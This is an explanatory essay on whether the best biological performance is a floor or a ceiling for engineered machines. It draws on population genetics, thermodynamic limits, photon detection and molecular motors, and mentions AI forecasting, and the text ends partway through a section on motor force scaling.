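# Are biological performance limits ceilings or floors for engineered systems?

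## What biological performance can tell an engineer

Living things and machines do many of the same jobs. Birds and aircraft fly, leaves and solar panels collect sunlight, and bone and steel bear loads. A bacterium makes a complete copy of itself, which factories so far do only in part. Biologists have measured how well organisms do many of these things, and people use these measurements as evidence of what machines could achieve. Some treat the best organism's performance as a minimum that engineers should be able to reach, because it shows that physics allows it. Others treat it as close to a maximum, because billions of years of natural selection may have left little to gain.

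How well machines compare with organisms today varies enormously by job. Aircraft carry cargo ten thousand times as heavy as the strongest birds can, at more than ten times the speed of the fastest, according to *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The same supplement describes algae as solar-powered factories, microns wide, that can double in number in less than a day. Nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw materials.

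### Best organism, best machine, physical limit

Performance on any function can be measured so that higher is better. Where a lower number is better, as with the energy an animal spends to run a kilometre, the measure is one divided by that number. On this measure, B is the best value that any organism reaches, E is the best value that any machine has reached so far, and L is the physical limit, the best value that the laws of physics allow under stated conditions.

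The floor reading is that engineers can eventually raise E to at least B, because the organism is an existence proof, a working example showing that B is physically possible. Yudkowsky and Soares hold this view and add that living structures "only set a lower bound for what's possible". The ceiling reading is that engineers cannot raise E much beyond B, because B is already near L. Jacob Cannell, who writes about the energy limits of brains and computers, defends something like it in *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Cannell's examples are the energy that cells spend on processing information, the eye's sensitivity to single particles of light, and the brain.

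The two readings are compatible. Nothing performs better than L, so if the floor reading is right, E ends up between B and L. When B is 90% of L, both readings hold, because engineers can match the organism and then improve on it by at most 11%. When B is a thousandth of L, engineers can still match the organism, but the ceiling reading is wrong by a factor of 1,000. The disagreement is therefore about the ratio B/L.

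An engineer can sometimes bound B/L without knowing L. Since E cannot exceed L, B/L cannot exceed B/E. If a machine beats every organism tenfold in a fair comparison, B is at most a tenth of the limit. But if organisms beat machines tenfold, B may be near the limit or the engineering may just be at an early stage, and finding out which requires calculating L.

*Function, Complexity and Thermodynamics in Adaptive and Intelligent Soft Matter Systems* (2026) compares the energy that various systems spend on handling information with the thermodynamic minimum, and places the chemical sensing of the gut bacterium *E. coli* close to that minimum. The nearest engineered hardware, chips whose circuits imitate neurons, is about five orders of magnitude less efficient than biology. These figures are broad ranges based on rough estimates, but a gap that size leaves plenty of room for error. If the placement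 is right, engineers have a great deal of room to improve before they match the bacterium and very little after that.

Oxygen transport may be a case of the opposite kind. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 1998 design by the nanotechnology researcher Rob Freitas for an artificial red blood cell, a diamond or corundum sphere one micron across that holds gas at 1,000 atmospheres. Freitas calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen per unit of volume as a real cell. If so, B/L is 1/236 or lower. Nobody has built one, and Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the exact design may well not work, so this is much weaker evidence than a flying aircraft.

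The floor reading also has a weak point. An organism proves that something is possible only at its own size and temperature, with its materials and in its surroundings. We can't infer from this whether engineers could do the same thing under other conditions, or how long they would take to learn how.

### What makes a comparison fair

In *Optimization principles, revisited*, the biophysicist William Bialek (2026) explains that a claim of near-perfection needs a mathematically precise measure of performance and a theory of the constraints that stop the measure from growing without limit. Ideally, somebody then measures the organism and compares the result with the theoretical maximum. Bialek also wants the problem to be hard, because we learn little from a high score if random arrangements of parts would also score well.

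Most of the difficulty comes from specifying the constraints. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion pointed out that animals don't get energy from food by nuclear fusion, so they fall about eleven orders of magnitude short of the best use of matter. Cannell replied that a cell-sized machine that assembles itself from common elements may be unable to use fusion. B/L for digestion is therefore either fairly high or extremely small, depending on whether the stated constraints allow fusion.

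Light detectors can be compared by the share of arriving photons (single particles of light) they register, for which L is 100%. *Controllable stimulation of retinal rod cells using single photons* (Phan, Cheng and colleagues, 2013) measured B for rod cells, the receptors for dim light, from the toad *Xenopus laevis*. The team used a crystal that turns some laser photons into pairs. When a detector caught one photon of a pair, a fast switch sent its twin down an optical fibre towards a single rod cell, so the team knew that exactly one photon was on its way. After correcting for photons lost in the fibre and for false signals in the dark, they found that the cells responded to 29% of photons (±4.7 percentage points). An earlier experiment on another toad species implied 6%. Phan and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the direction of the light, which hit the cells from the side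 in the older experiment but travelled along their length in the new one, as it does in an eye.

*Detecting Infrared Single Photons with Near-Unity System Detection Efficiency* (Chang, Los and colleagues, 2020) reports superconducting nanowire detectors that register between 94% and 99.5% of photons. This is about three times the toad's E, and it leaves engineers little room for improvement.

The conditions were very different, though. The rod cells detected green light at 20°C, while the nanowires detect infrared and need extreme cold. *Detecting single infrared photons toward optimal system detection efficiency* (2020) reports 98% efficiency for a similar detector at 0.8 degrees above absolute zero and 95% at 2.1 degrees, a temperature that a compact cooler can maintain. The nanowires would compare much less favorably if we counted the cooler's weight and power.

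Bialek, meanwhile, treats photon counting in vision as close to the best possible. This doesn't contradict the 29%, which uses a different measure and a different limit. Rod cells produce some false signals in darkness, which limit how reliably an animal can count photons. Given that noise, the retina's circuits filter the signals so well that it would be very hard to do better. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) claims more generally that many biological systems perform close to their physical limits. Even when such claims are true, an engineer who is free to replace the rods can still have a lot of room for improvement.

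Size also matters because the physics changes with scale. The LessWrong contributors argued about whether the vertebrate retina, which has its wiring in front of the light-sensitive cells, is a mistake. One reply was that this arrangement saves space, which helps small eyes most because the retina's area grows with the square of the eye's radius while the eye's volume grows with the cube. A design that looks clumsy in a large eye can therefore work well in a small one.

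Comparisons between cells and factories also need to account for inputs. A cell in a nutrient broth starts with ready-made molecules, while a factory may start with ore, so ignoring inputs credits the cell with work that something else did.

The last item is whether to count the energy used to build and run the system. Bialek notes that the receptors that count single photons are among the most metabolically active cells in the human body, and that nobody knows how to weigh this energy use against the benefit of seeing in the dark. Building a machine can take more energy than running it, and leaving out construction can overrate a device that performs superbly but takes years to recover the energy used to build it.

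### Why the winner can change with the measure

Even under fair conditions, the choice of measure can determine the result. In the LessWrong discussion, one contributor compared plants with a 39%-efficient solar cell connected to equipment that turns electricity into chemical fuel at up to 95% efficiency, and estimated that the plants were about ten times less efficient. Cannell objected that the low figure for plants, 3–6%, counts only harvestable biomass. Photosynthetic cells convert up to 28% of the energy in sunlight into ATP, the molecule that fuels cells, and by that measure the gap nearly closes. A third contributor doubted that either comparison meant much, since ATP can help a plant grow but can't run a power grid. That seems right to me if the aim is to name an overall winner, but an engineer with a specific purpose, such as making fuel, can still choose a measure that fits it.

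Flight has the same problem. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) ranks a machine first on one measure of efficiency and a butterfly first on another.

These reversals come from the trade-off frontier, which biologists call the Pareto front. It is the set of designs that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space* (Sheftel, Shoval and colleagues, 2013) starts from the observation that no single body can be the best at every task an animal has to perform. Natural selection therefore favours different compromises in different places, because the best compromise depends on which task matters most in a given niche (*Evolutionary tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the morphology of ammonite shells*).

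Insect eyes give a numerical example of this. An insect's eye can be modeled as a ball of radius R covered with lenses of width d. Each lens covers an angle of about d/R, so smaller lenses give a finer image. But smaller lenses also blur the image more, because light passing through a lens spreads by an angle of about λ/d, where λ is the wavelength. The eye is sharpest when the two angles are equal, which gives d = √(λR). Horace Barlow checked this on insects in a Cambridge museum and found that lens size does grow with the square root of head size. In dim light, however, wider lenses help because they collect more photons, although they capture less detail. Bialek therefore expects only big, slow insects that fly in the midday sun to reach the optical limit, which is roughly what biologists find.

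Cannell claims that evolution "reliably finds pareto optimal designs", meaning that no design can beat an organism on one measure without doing worse on another. If so, nobody will build an artificial cell that does everything a real cell does ten times better. But a machine does not have to do everything a cell does, so an engineer who cares about one measure can improve it greatly by giving up the others. This weakens the case for treating biological performance as a ceiling.

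Engineers can also shift the frontier. One contributor described a study of swimming bacteria in which all but two species had shapes on the frontier between swimming fast, steering accurately by chemical signals and needing few resources to build. Long rods steer well but take a lot of resources to build. An engineer who wants long rods can grow them in a tank with plenty of food, where the extra resources hardly matter.

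### Doubling times and payback times

A shorter doubling time means faster self-copying, so B, E and L should describe the growth rate rather than the doubling time. For steady exponential growth at rate r, the doubling time is 0.693 divided by r, so an alga that doubles in a day grows at 0.693 per day. The alga is an existence proof that a self-copying system can double in a day. The floor reading adds that engineers can eventually build one that doubles in a day or less. The ceiling reading treats a day as the shortest doubling time industry could ever reach, which requires a separate argument that algae are near the limit.

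Payback time is a related quantity. A solar panel's energy payback time, for instance, is how long the panel takes to produce the energy used to make it. If equipment takes a time T to produce enough to replace itself, and its owners reinvest everything, the stock K grows according to dK/dt = K/T. This is exponential growth at a rate of 1/T, with a doubling time of 0.693 × T. Real growth is slower because new equipment also needs inputs that the old equipment does not make, so 1/T is an upper bound on the growth rate.

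Damon Binder applies this reasoning to whole industries in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* (2026), counting all the inputs an industry needs, not just energy. Binder gets a payback time of 0.082 years, about a month, for today's electric power generation. For a power sector built from large solar farms, it is 1.566 years, which limits growth to 0.64 per year, so the sector would take at least thirteen months to double. The alga is several hundred times faster. But it is a single cell floating in water, so the comparison fails nearly every test of fairness above, and it is hard to say how much of the gap would remain in a fair one.

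### How the question came up in AI forecasting

Much of the recent interest in these comparisons comes from people trying to forecast artificial intelligence. In December 2019, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, announced a project to compare evolved and engineered solutions across many functions, hoping to learn how machine minds would compare with evolved ones. Its *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) lists 32 candidate functions, including jumping, pumping blood, adhesiveness and toxicity.

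For each function, the group planned to collect the best biological and engineered designs and ask how long engineers took to reach half of the biological performance, to match it and to double it. It also planned to ask what the curve of progress looked like around the time of matching, and how much energy or mass the first machines to match biology used compared with the organisms. Finally, it would ask how long engineers then took to find a more efficient design, and how closely their first successful designs resembled the evolved ones. The more similar the answers were across functions, the more strongly the group would expect AI to follow the same pattern.

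The project never got that far, and its page still has a notice that there are no results. The case study that followed was on flight. When it was finished in December 2020, Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote in *Flights of wonder* that evolution "mostly won". In October 2022 the group added one more aircraft, the solar-powered Airbus Zephyr S, which changed the result on one of the two measures in favour of the engineers. E is the best machine that anyone has thought to look up, so a better one may exist.

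Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors", written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used the computing power of brains to estimate when human-level AI might arrive, so it needed a way to convert between the performance of evolved and designed hardware. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report compared a collection of evolved and designed systems to see which did better, and settled on a penalty of one order of magnitude for AI.

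## Why evolution gets close to some physical limits and not others

Organisms perform close to the physical limit on some tasks and far below it on others. Much of the difference comes from how natural selection works. Copying errors change DNA at random, regardless of what would be useful, and changes that help their carriers reproduce tend to become more common. A useful, physically possible design may therefore never appear, may be lost soon after it appears, or may spread too slowly to matter.

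### Mutation, spread and fixation

Every new design starts as a copying error in an old one, so evolution only tries designs that are a small step from something already alive. Suppose cells miscopy any given letter of DNA about once in 100 million copies. In a population of a million, a particular one-letter change then appears roughly once every hundred generations.

Most helpful mutations vanish soon after they arise, because a new mutation has a single carrier who may die young for unrelated reasons. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that if carriers leave on average 1 + s times as many offspring as everyone else, the mutation has a chance of about 2s of reaching fixation, meaning that the whole population has it. A 3% advantage, which is large for a single mutation, therefore gives a 6% chance. If that mutation arises once every hundred generations, the average wait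 for one that reaches fixation is about 1,700 generations.

The successful copy then has to spread, which takes about (2/s) ln N generations for a copy with advantage s in a population of N. For a 3% advantage and a population of 100,000, this comes to 768 generations. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives the same figure, but for a population of a million it gives 2,763 generations, where the formula gives 921. The time grows with the logarithm of population size, so this tenfold increase in population adds only about 20%. The formula gives 2,763 for a 1% advantage.

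| Advantage (s) | Population (N) | Chance of fixation | Generations to fixation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100,000 | 6% | 768 |
| 3% | 1,000,000 | 6% | 921 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 2% | 2,763 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 27,631 |

How many years this takes depends on the organism. At 25 years per generation, 921 generations of humans take 23,000 years. By the same formula, ten billion bacteria that divide every hour would need 1,535 generations, or 64 days. The mutation would also appear almost immediately, since at the same error rate it would arise a hundred times in every generation. We should therefore expect microbes, and the cell machinery that animals inherited from them, to be more thoroughly optimized than the recent features of large animals.

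The slow spread of beneficial mutations matters most when conditions change. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, consider a mutation with a 0.1% advantage that starts in 0.01% of a population. It takes 9,200 generations to reach half the population, or 230,000 years for humans. Selection in the wild is usually weak, so delays like this are common. For example, adults have benefited from digesting milk for only 5,000 to 10,000 years, and the genes for it have not reached every human population.

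### Five reasons the search falls short

Some designs only work when several parts change together. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a device that needs five genes, each of which 10% of the population carries independently. Only one individual in 100,000 has all five, so even an enormous advantage would almost never spread. Complex devices can still evolve one part at a time. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to those who also have gene A. While 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of fixation is 0.1%. Once everyone has A, the chance is 10%. But this only works if A is useful by itself. The supplement gives this as the reason why freely rotating wheels have evolved only three times, each time as a molecular machine. It may not be the only reason, since a large wheel in an animal would also twist its own blood vessels.

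Inherited layouts are another obstacle. The nerve that connects a giraffe's brain to its larynx runs down the neck, loops around the main artery near the heart and comes back up. It is fifteen feet long, and signals take ten to twenty times longer than they would on a direct route. In fish, the matching nerve runs straight from the brain to the gills. As necks grew longer, the nerve stretched, because rerouting it would have taken several changes at once, none of them useful without the others.

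Chance can also overwhelm weak selection. In a finite population, genes become more or less common partly by luck, which biologists call genetic drift. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, explain that harmful mutations commonly reach fixation when N times s is around 1 or smaller. A commenter on the forum thread *[SEQ RERUN] Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives a fuller formula for the chance of fixation, of which 2s is an approximation:

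P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

The formula implies that a mutation lowering fitness by one part in 100,000 reaches fixation 81% as often as a neutral mutation in a population of 10,000, but practically never in a population of a million. Improvement stalls once the next step would raise fitness by less than roughly 1/N, even if many such steps remain. The geneticist Michael Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier. Traits that depend on hundreds of genes are especially prone to stalling this way, because selection on each gene is weak.

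Competing demands on one body hold back individual traits even when selection is strong. The human brain makes up 2% of body mass and uses about 20% of the body's energy. A bigger one might think better, but our ancestors were often short of food, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. The zoologist R. McNeill Alexander wrote this kind of compromise as an equation, which Kempes, Koehl and West (2019), in *The Scales That Limit*, build on. If k is the safety factor of a body part, such as a bone, then:

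total cost = (chance of failure at k) × (cost of failure) + (cost of growing, using and maintaining the part at k)

Even the bones that natural selection favors most fall short of the physical limit on strength, because the strongest possible bones would take too much energy to grow and carry.

Finally, there are many materials and temperatures that cells can't use. Bostrom and Sandberg note that adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface with a nanoscale tool would take more than 6.1 electronvolts, about twenty times the energy a cell gets from one molecule of ATP. Some bacteria make microscopic metal crystals but can't join them into solid metal. Smelting iron takes a furnace, and no known organism grows above about 122°C. Natural selection selects among the things proteins can build in water, and proteins are held in shape mostly by weak forces.

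### The argument over optimality

Biologists disagree about how much these obstacles matter. Gould and Lewontin argued that many features of organisms are by-products, like the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice that gave their paper its title. Any dome on four round arches has spandrels, the tapering triangles between the arches. The mosaics at St Mark's fit them so well that the triangles look designed to hold them, but the artists used the space they were given. Similarly, *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny front legs, but they may have shrunk simply because the head and hind legs grew.

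Gould and Lewontin objected mainly to biologists' method. Biologists would split an organism into traits and explain each one as the best design for its job. If a trait turned out to be a poor design, they would call it a compromise that made the whole animal as good as possible. With enough freedom to invent trade-offs, nobody can find evidence against optimality. In one of Gould and Lewontin's examples, a researcher put a stuffed male near the nests of mountain bluebirds and found that returning males became less aggressive towards it, and towards their mates, after the eggs were laid. The researcher argued that a male with eggs in the nest no longer risks raising another male's young. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males had seen the same dummy before and may have recognized it. When another team repeated the experiment on eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates,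 and the team proposed that this was because mates are scarcer in that species.

This is a good objection to untested stories, but it doesn't show that organisms perform badly. Gould and Lewontin regarded selection as the most important mechanism of evolution, and they accepted that some patterns must reflect good design. For example, brain size rises with roughly the 0.66 power of body size across the major groups of vertebrates, which they thought was too consistent to be an accident.

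The paper drew sharp replies, including a parody by the biologist Queller (1995), *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*. Biologists who use optimality models also defended them on narrower grounds. Such a model specifies the available designs, a measure of success and the constraints, and predicts what the organism should look like. If the prediction fails, some constraint in the model is missing or wrong, so the model tests our understanding and doesn't prove that organisms are optimal. According to Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models & the test of adaptationism*, many models rest on the stronger assumption that selection will overcome any genetic or developmental constraint on an important trait. Modelers favor traits with an obvious link to reproduction, such as feeding behavior and the ratio of sons to daughters, where this assumption is most plausible.

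Gould and Lewontin's worry comes back if modelers keep adding constraints until the model fits. To avoid this, they have to work out the constraints before looking at the organism, or derive a prediction that holds whatever the details are. *Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space* (Shoval, Sheftel and colleagues, 2012) makes a prediction of the second kind. Suppose animals have two tasks, and each animal is plotted as a point by its traits. Each task has a best point, called its archetype, and performance on the task falls with distance from it. Draw a line between the two archetypes. If an animal is a distance h from the line, and the nearest point on the line lies a and b from the archetypes, then by Pythagoras the animal is √(a² + h²) and √(b² + h²) from them. Moving straight to the line would shorten both distances and make the animal better at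 both tasks. Selection should therefore leave only animals on the line. With three tasks, they should fill a triangle.

The relative areas of rodents' molars fall on a line, leaving most of the space of possible teeth empty. Shoval and colleagues report triangles in the body measurements of Darwin's finches. *The Mass-Longevity Triangle* (Szekely, Korem and colleagues, 2015) plots 2,105 warm-blooded species by the logarithms of body mass and lifespan. The species roughly fill a triangle, with bats, shrews and whales near its corners. Sheftel and colleagues showed that the edges of these shapes usually curve a little if performance falls off in less regular ways.

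Edelaar questioned how the team had tested the theory, and they defended their tests in *Response to comment on "Evolutionary trade-offs, Pareto optimality"* (2013). Points can also fall along a line for other reasons. Gould and Lewontin cite a calculation, based on breeding experiments with mice, that selection for body size alone makes brain size follow along a line with a slope of 0.35. That line comes from how mice grow and doesn't show which brain is best. Even a species exactly on the frontier may be far from the physical limit, because the archetypes are only the best bodies of a given type, and engineers can consider other types.

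Consistent patterns across many species are better evidence of a physical limit. When a trait changes smoothly with size over a wide range of species, Kempes and colleagues infer that one or a few physical constraints dominate it, or that selection can optimize it independently of other traits. They add that a theory of the constraint can be checked by whether it also predicts the largest and smallest sizes at which the body plan can survive. But their optimum is again the best for a particular body plan.

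### Bostrom and Sandberg's test

An engineer who wants to outperform an organism can apply these arguments case by case. Bostrom and Sandberg's "evolutionary optimality challenge" is to explain, for any proposed improvement, why the organism has not already evolved it. They designed the challenge for changes to the human body, such as drugs that improve memory, and accept three kinds of answer.

Bostrom and Sandberg's "The Wisdom of Nature" gives three reasons why evolution may have left room for improvement. The first is that the trade-offs have changed. A brain that burns more energy was a liability when food was scarce, but we can feed one now. The second is that we want something different from what selection rewards. The paper compares this to a mediocre technician who could never design a BMW but could convert one into a crude rain collector. The third is that evolution could not reach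 a better design, because cells can't make it at all, every small step towards it makes matters worse, or there has not been enough time. The human appendix may be a case where small steps make matters worse. Removing it would probably have helped our ancestors, but a smaller appendix gets infected more easily, so selection can't shrink it gradually.

If none of these answers applies, we should suspect a hidden drawback. For example, drugs that reduce the need for sleep may have one. Modern people can easily eat more to replace the energy that sleep saves, but sleep also has other functions that nobody understands well. Bostrom and Sandberg also warn against concluding too quickly that evolution was incapable of an improvement. That answer holds only if cells have no way to get the same effect, whether by the engineer's method or another.

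*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) updates the test but keeps the same three answers under slightly different names. It adds in a footnote that beating evolution "at its own game" will become more plausible as technology advances. The test therefore helps identify where gains are likely with limited understanding, but it is a weak argument for any permanent ceiling.

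Machines usually pass the test easily. A jet engine uses metals and temperatures that no cell can handle, and it doesn't have to heal, grow or reproduce. It is much harder to defend a claim that an ancient enzyme can be made much more efficient using the same amino acids and under the same conditions.

### The case that cells and brains are near the limit

Jacob Cannell has argued that evolution got close to thermodynamic limits anyway, at least for handling information. Under Landauer's limit, erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. This is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. One molecule of ATP supplies about 0.3 electronvolts, or sixteen times as much, so a molecular machine that uses one ATP to set one bit could become at most sixteen times more efficient.

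Some of that factor improves reliability. If two states of a molecule differ in energy by only kT ln 2, random thermal motion leaves it in the wrong state a third of the time. With a difference of 0.3 electronvolts, it is in the wrong state about one time in 75,000. For small, old molecular machines, Cannell's argument is strong, and it agrees with the estimate that *E. coli* senses chemicals at close to the thermodynamic minimum.

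The brain is harder to judge. It runs on about 20 watts and has very roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each passes on one signal per second, a signal uses 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, nearly 70 million times Landauer's limit. Cannell argues that this comparison is wrong because a synapse does the work of many bit operations and sending signals along wires also takes energy. Both points are fair, but they make the result depend on how many operations a synapse counts as and which wires the engineer may use, neither of which comes from thermodynamics alone.

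Landauer's limit also applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which rarely erases anything, could in principle go below it. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* mentions a 1990s analysis by Eric Drexler and Ralph Merkle of a more nearly reversible system that would release 10,000 times less heat per operation than Drexler's earlier design. Nobody has built either one, but if such machines can work, the limit for irreversible computing is not a ceiling for engineered systems.

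Cannell also points out that whales and elephants have far more room for large brains than humans do, yet their neuron and synapse counts levelled off within about an order of magnitude of ours. Cannell suggests that a bigger human brain would not get enough experience in one lifetime to learn from, by analogy with a rule that relates a language model's size to the training data it needs. Another contributor doubted that anyone could apply that rule to neurons and years of life to within an order of magnitude. Others replied that brains face limits that machines don't, such as the birth canal, and that a designer can make a risky change and fix its side effects at the same time. The levelling off may show only that larger brains have similar drawbacks for all large mammals.

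Cannell agrees that machines beat organisms on many measures. He says this is because organisms have to build themselves out of common local materials, while a jet or a chip factory can use rare elements, global supply chains and very high temperatures. He thinks the main benefit is high energy density, which helps engines and fast processors. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than the fastest neurons.

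This narrows the disagreement a great deal. Cannell mostly means L for a machine that assembles itself from ordinary materials at ordinary temperatures, while his opponents mostly mean L for anything physics allows. For forecasts, it is more useful to ask which limit applies to the machines people will build. A factory that must make all its own parts from local ore faces some of a cell's constraints, though it can still heat materials in a furnace.

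### What the theory predicts

If this account is right, organisms should be close to the physical limit on a measure when selection for it has been long and strong, when that measure matters more than the others, and when small improvements can get most of the way to the limit. The rotating enzyme that makes ATP is a good candidate. It is ancient, most cells depend on it, and wasting energy is a constant disadvantage. We would expect it to be highly efficient, with little room for engineers to do better on that measure.

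Bird wings should get less close to the physical limit on gliding, because a bird also has to take off, turn, flap, land and fold its wings. An aircraft that only has to glide should therefore glide better. Leaves should be better at the early steps of capturing light, which are much the same in all plants, than at turning sunlight into harvested crops, which selection never rewarded. Organisms should fall furthest short of the limit in strength, wherever the strongest material needs a furnace or chemical bonds that enzymes can't easily form.

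It is harder to judge how close evolution has come to the limit on copying speed. Bacteria in a rich broth gain a lot from dividing quickly, but most bacteria spend much of their lives short of food, when surviving matters more. The fastest species may be close to the limit for a cell made of protein, but that limit could be far from the one for other kinds of self-copying machine.

The theory would be hard to defend if engineers, using only materials and conditions available to a cell, outperformed an ancient enzyme tenfold on the measure selection rewards most. It would also be hard to defend if organisms turned out to be near the physical limit on many measures that have hardly affected their survival.

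## Muscles, molecular motors and engines

ATP synthase, the rotating enzyme that makes ATP, is close to the physical limit on efficiency, as expected if natural selection works as the previous section describes. But a motor needs more than efficiency. A bird's flight muscles also have to be strong and quick enough to lift the bird, including their own weight. Force per unit mass and power per unit mass measure these abilities, and the comparison between machines and organisms is quite different for each.

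### How four motors turn energy into work

Muscles use food to make ATP, which powers the myosin molecules that do the pulling. Myosin heads grip a protein filament called actin, swing, and let go when a new ATP molecule binds. Cells lose roughly half of the food's energy as heat while making ATP, and myosin turns at best about half of the rest into work. Muscles also use ATP to pump calcium, which switches contraction on and off. As a result, a cyclist's legs deliver about a quarter of the food's energy to the pedals.

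ATP synthase sits in a membrane with more hydrogen ions on one side. Ions flowing through the enzyme turn a ring attached to a shaft. The turning shaft bends three sites where the enzyme joins two smaller molecules into ATP, so each full turn makes three ATP molecules. The enzyme loses a little energy as heat.

An electric motor sends current through coils in a magnetic field, and the resulting force turns a rotor. The coils heat up because they have electrical resistance. The iron core also heats up as its magnetic field changes, and friction wastes a little more energy.

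A heat engine uses hot gas to push a piston or a turbine blade, and must then release the leftover heat to its surroundings. An engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature T_h and releases it at T_c can turn at most 1 − T_c/T_h of the heat into work, which is the Carnot limit. With gas at 1,600°C and surroundings at 27°C, the limit is 84%.

The Carnot limit does not apply to the other three, because they don't run on heat. A muscle could hardly do so, since a ten-degree temperature difference inside a warm body would allow an efficiency of only 3%. At the scale of molecules it would be harder still. Any temperature difference steep enough to drive a molecular machine would even out before the machine finished a cycle, as Brown and Sivak (2019), in *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines*, explain. The limit for these motors is free energy, the part of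 an energy supply that can do work at a constant temperature. Electricity consists entirely of free energy. In a living cell, splitting one ATP molecule supplies about 20 kT, or 0.5 electronvolts. (The previous section's 0.3 electronvolts is the value at standard concentrations.)

| Motor | Main losses | Limit on efficiency | Efficiency reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle | Making ATP, myosin's own losses, calcium pumps | Free energy of food, near 100% | About 25% from food |
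| ATP synthase | Keeping the rotation going forward | Free energy of the ion flow, 100% | About 90% |
| Electric motor | Heat in coils and iron, friction | 100% | Above 95% in large motors |
| Heat engine | Heat released to the surroundings | Carnot limit, 84% in the example above | About 64% in the best gas power plants |

### Efficiency and the cost of speed

The 90% figure comes from Wagoner and Dill's *Mechanisms for achieving high speed and efficiency in biomolecular machines* (2019) and applies to the enzyme in animal mitochondria, which make most of a cell's ATP. Each copy of the enzyme makes hundreds of ATP molecules per second, and a person makes and uses about their own body weight in ATP every day. Brown and Sivak report experiments in which the part of the enzyme that makes ATP came close to 100%.

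A rough calculation supports this. Rospars and Meyer-Vernet (2016), in *Force per cross-sectional area from molecules to muscles*, list a torque of 40 piconewton-nanometres for the bacterial version. (A piconewton is a trillionth of a newton.) Each ATP molecule corresponds to a third of a turn, or 2.09 radians, so the work per ATP is 40 × 2.09 = 84 piconewton-nanometres. At room temperature, 20 kT is 82 piconewton-nanometres, which agrees within measurement error. So B/L is about 0.9, which makes this the clearest case for the ceiling reading.

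The remaining 10% pays for speed. Every cycle of a molecular machine can also run backwards, and the ratio of forward to backward cycles is:

forward / backward = e^((Δμ − w)/kT)

Here Δμ is the free energy input per cycle and w is the work output. At 100% efficiency the two are equal, so the ratio of forward to backward cycles is 1 and the machine makes no progress on average. An enzyme that takes in 22 kT and stores 20 kT completes about seven forward cycles for each backward one.

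Kinesin, a protein that walks along filaments carrying cargo in the cell, wastes most of its energy under normal conditions. It takes 8-nanometre steps and stalls at a load of about 6 piconewtons, so its work per step is at most about 48 piconewton-nanometres, a bit under 60% of the energy in one ATP molecule. At that load it has stopped moving forward. Heat engines have a similar trade-off between efficiency and speed. Heat only flows across a temperature difference, so an engine at the Carnot limit would run infinitely slowly.

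For a given mechanism, more speed means less efficiency, but evolution can change the mechanism. Wagoner and Dill model a machine with a chemical step, which takes in energy, and a mechanical step, which does the work. Suppose the machine gets 20 kT from its fuel and does 12 kT of work. If it releases all 20 kT in the chemical step, the mechanical step is 12 kT uphill, and the machine has to wait a long time for random thermal motion to push it uphill. It runs fastest if the chemical step stores 16 kT by straining the protein like a spring, and the mechanical step releases that energy. Each step then goes downhill by 4 kT. The efficiency is still 60%, but the machine can be orders of magnitude faster.

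Another trick is to split one large step into several small ones. The time needed to cross an energy barrier grows exponentially with its height, so crossing four barriers of 10 kT is trillions of times faster than crossing one of 40 kT. Experiments suggest that biological machines commonly use both tricks, and designers of synthetic machines could copy them.

Muscle is much easier to beat, but only with large machines. A gas power plant with 64% efficiency feeding an electric motor with 95% efficiency turns about 61% of the fuel's energy into work, more than twice what a cyclist gets from food. Hess and Saper, in *Engineering with biomolecular motors*, put both motor proteins and modern engines at 40–60%, and point out that heat engines and electric motors lose far more of their energy as they shrink. *The fastest animals and vehicles are neither the biggest nor the fastest* assumes that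 the efficiency of helicopter engines grows with the fourth root of their mass, so an engine sixteen times lighter would be half as efficient. Muscle avoids this problem because it consists of enormous numbers of molecular motors, each of which is efficient.

Synthetic molecular motors are far less efficient than biological ones. Hess, Katira and Rodriguez (2024) report in *The force has limits* that some turn as little as a billionth of their input energy into work, and they think widespread use would require more than 1%. Hess and Saper put the requirement at 10%, which only motor proteins exceed. At this scale, biology is useful as a floor because it proves that a motor ten nanometres wide can be efficient, though engineers have yet to build one.

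### Two laws for maximum force

*Molecules, muscles, and machines* (Marden and Allen, 2002) compared the maximum force of motors with their mass, from single protein molecules to jet engines and rockets. Marden had already found a common pattern among flying animals. According to Penn State's *Unified physics theory explains animals running flying swimming*, a student suggested adding jet engines, an idea Marden at first dismissed as ridiculous. The motors fell into two groups.

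Some motors push or pull a load steadily in one direction. Marden and Allen's sample of these included four kinds of protein (myosin, kinesin, dynein and RNA polymerase), muscle cells, whole muscles, winches, linear actuators and rockets. Their maximum force grows with the two-thirds power of motor mass. Hess and colleagues give the constant as about 1,000 newtons for a motor of one kilogram, so with m in kilograms:

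F ≈ 1,000 × m^(2/3) newtons

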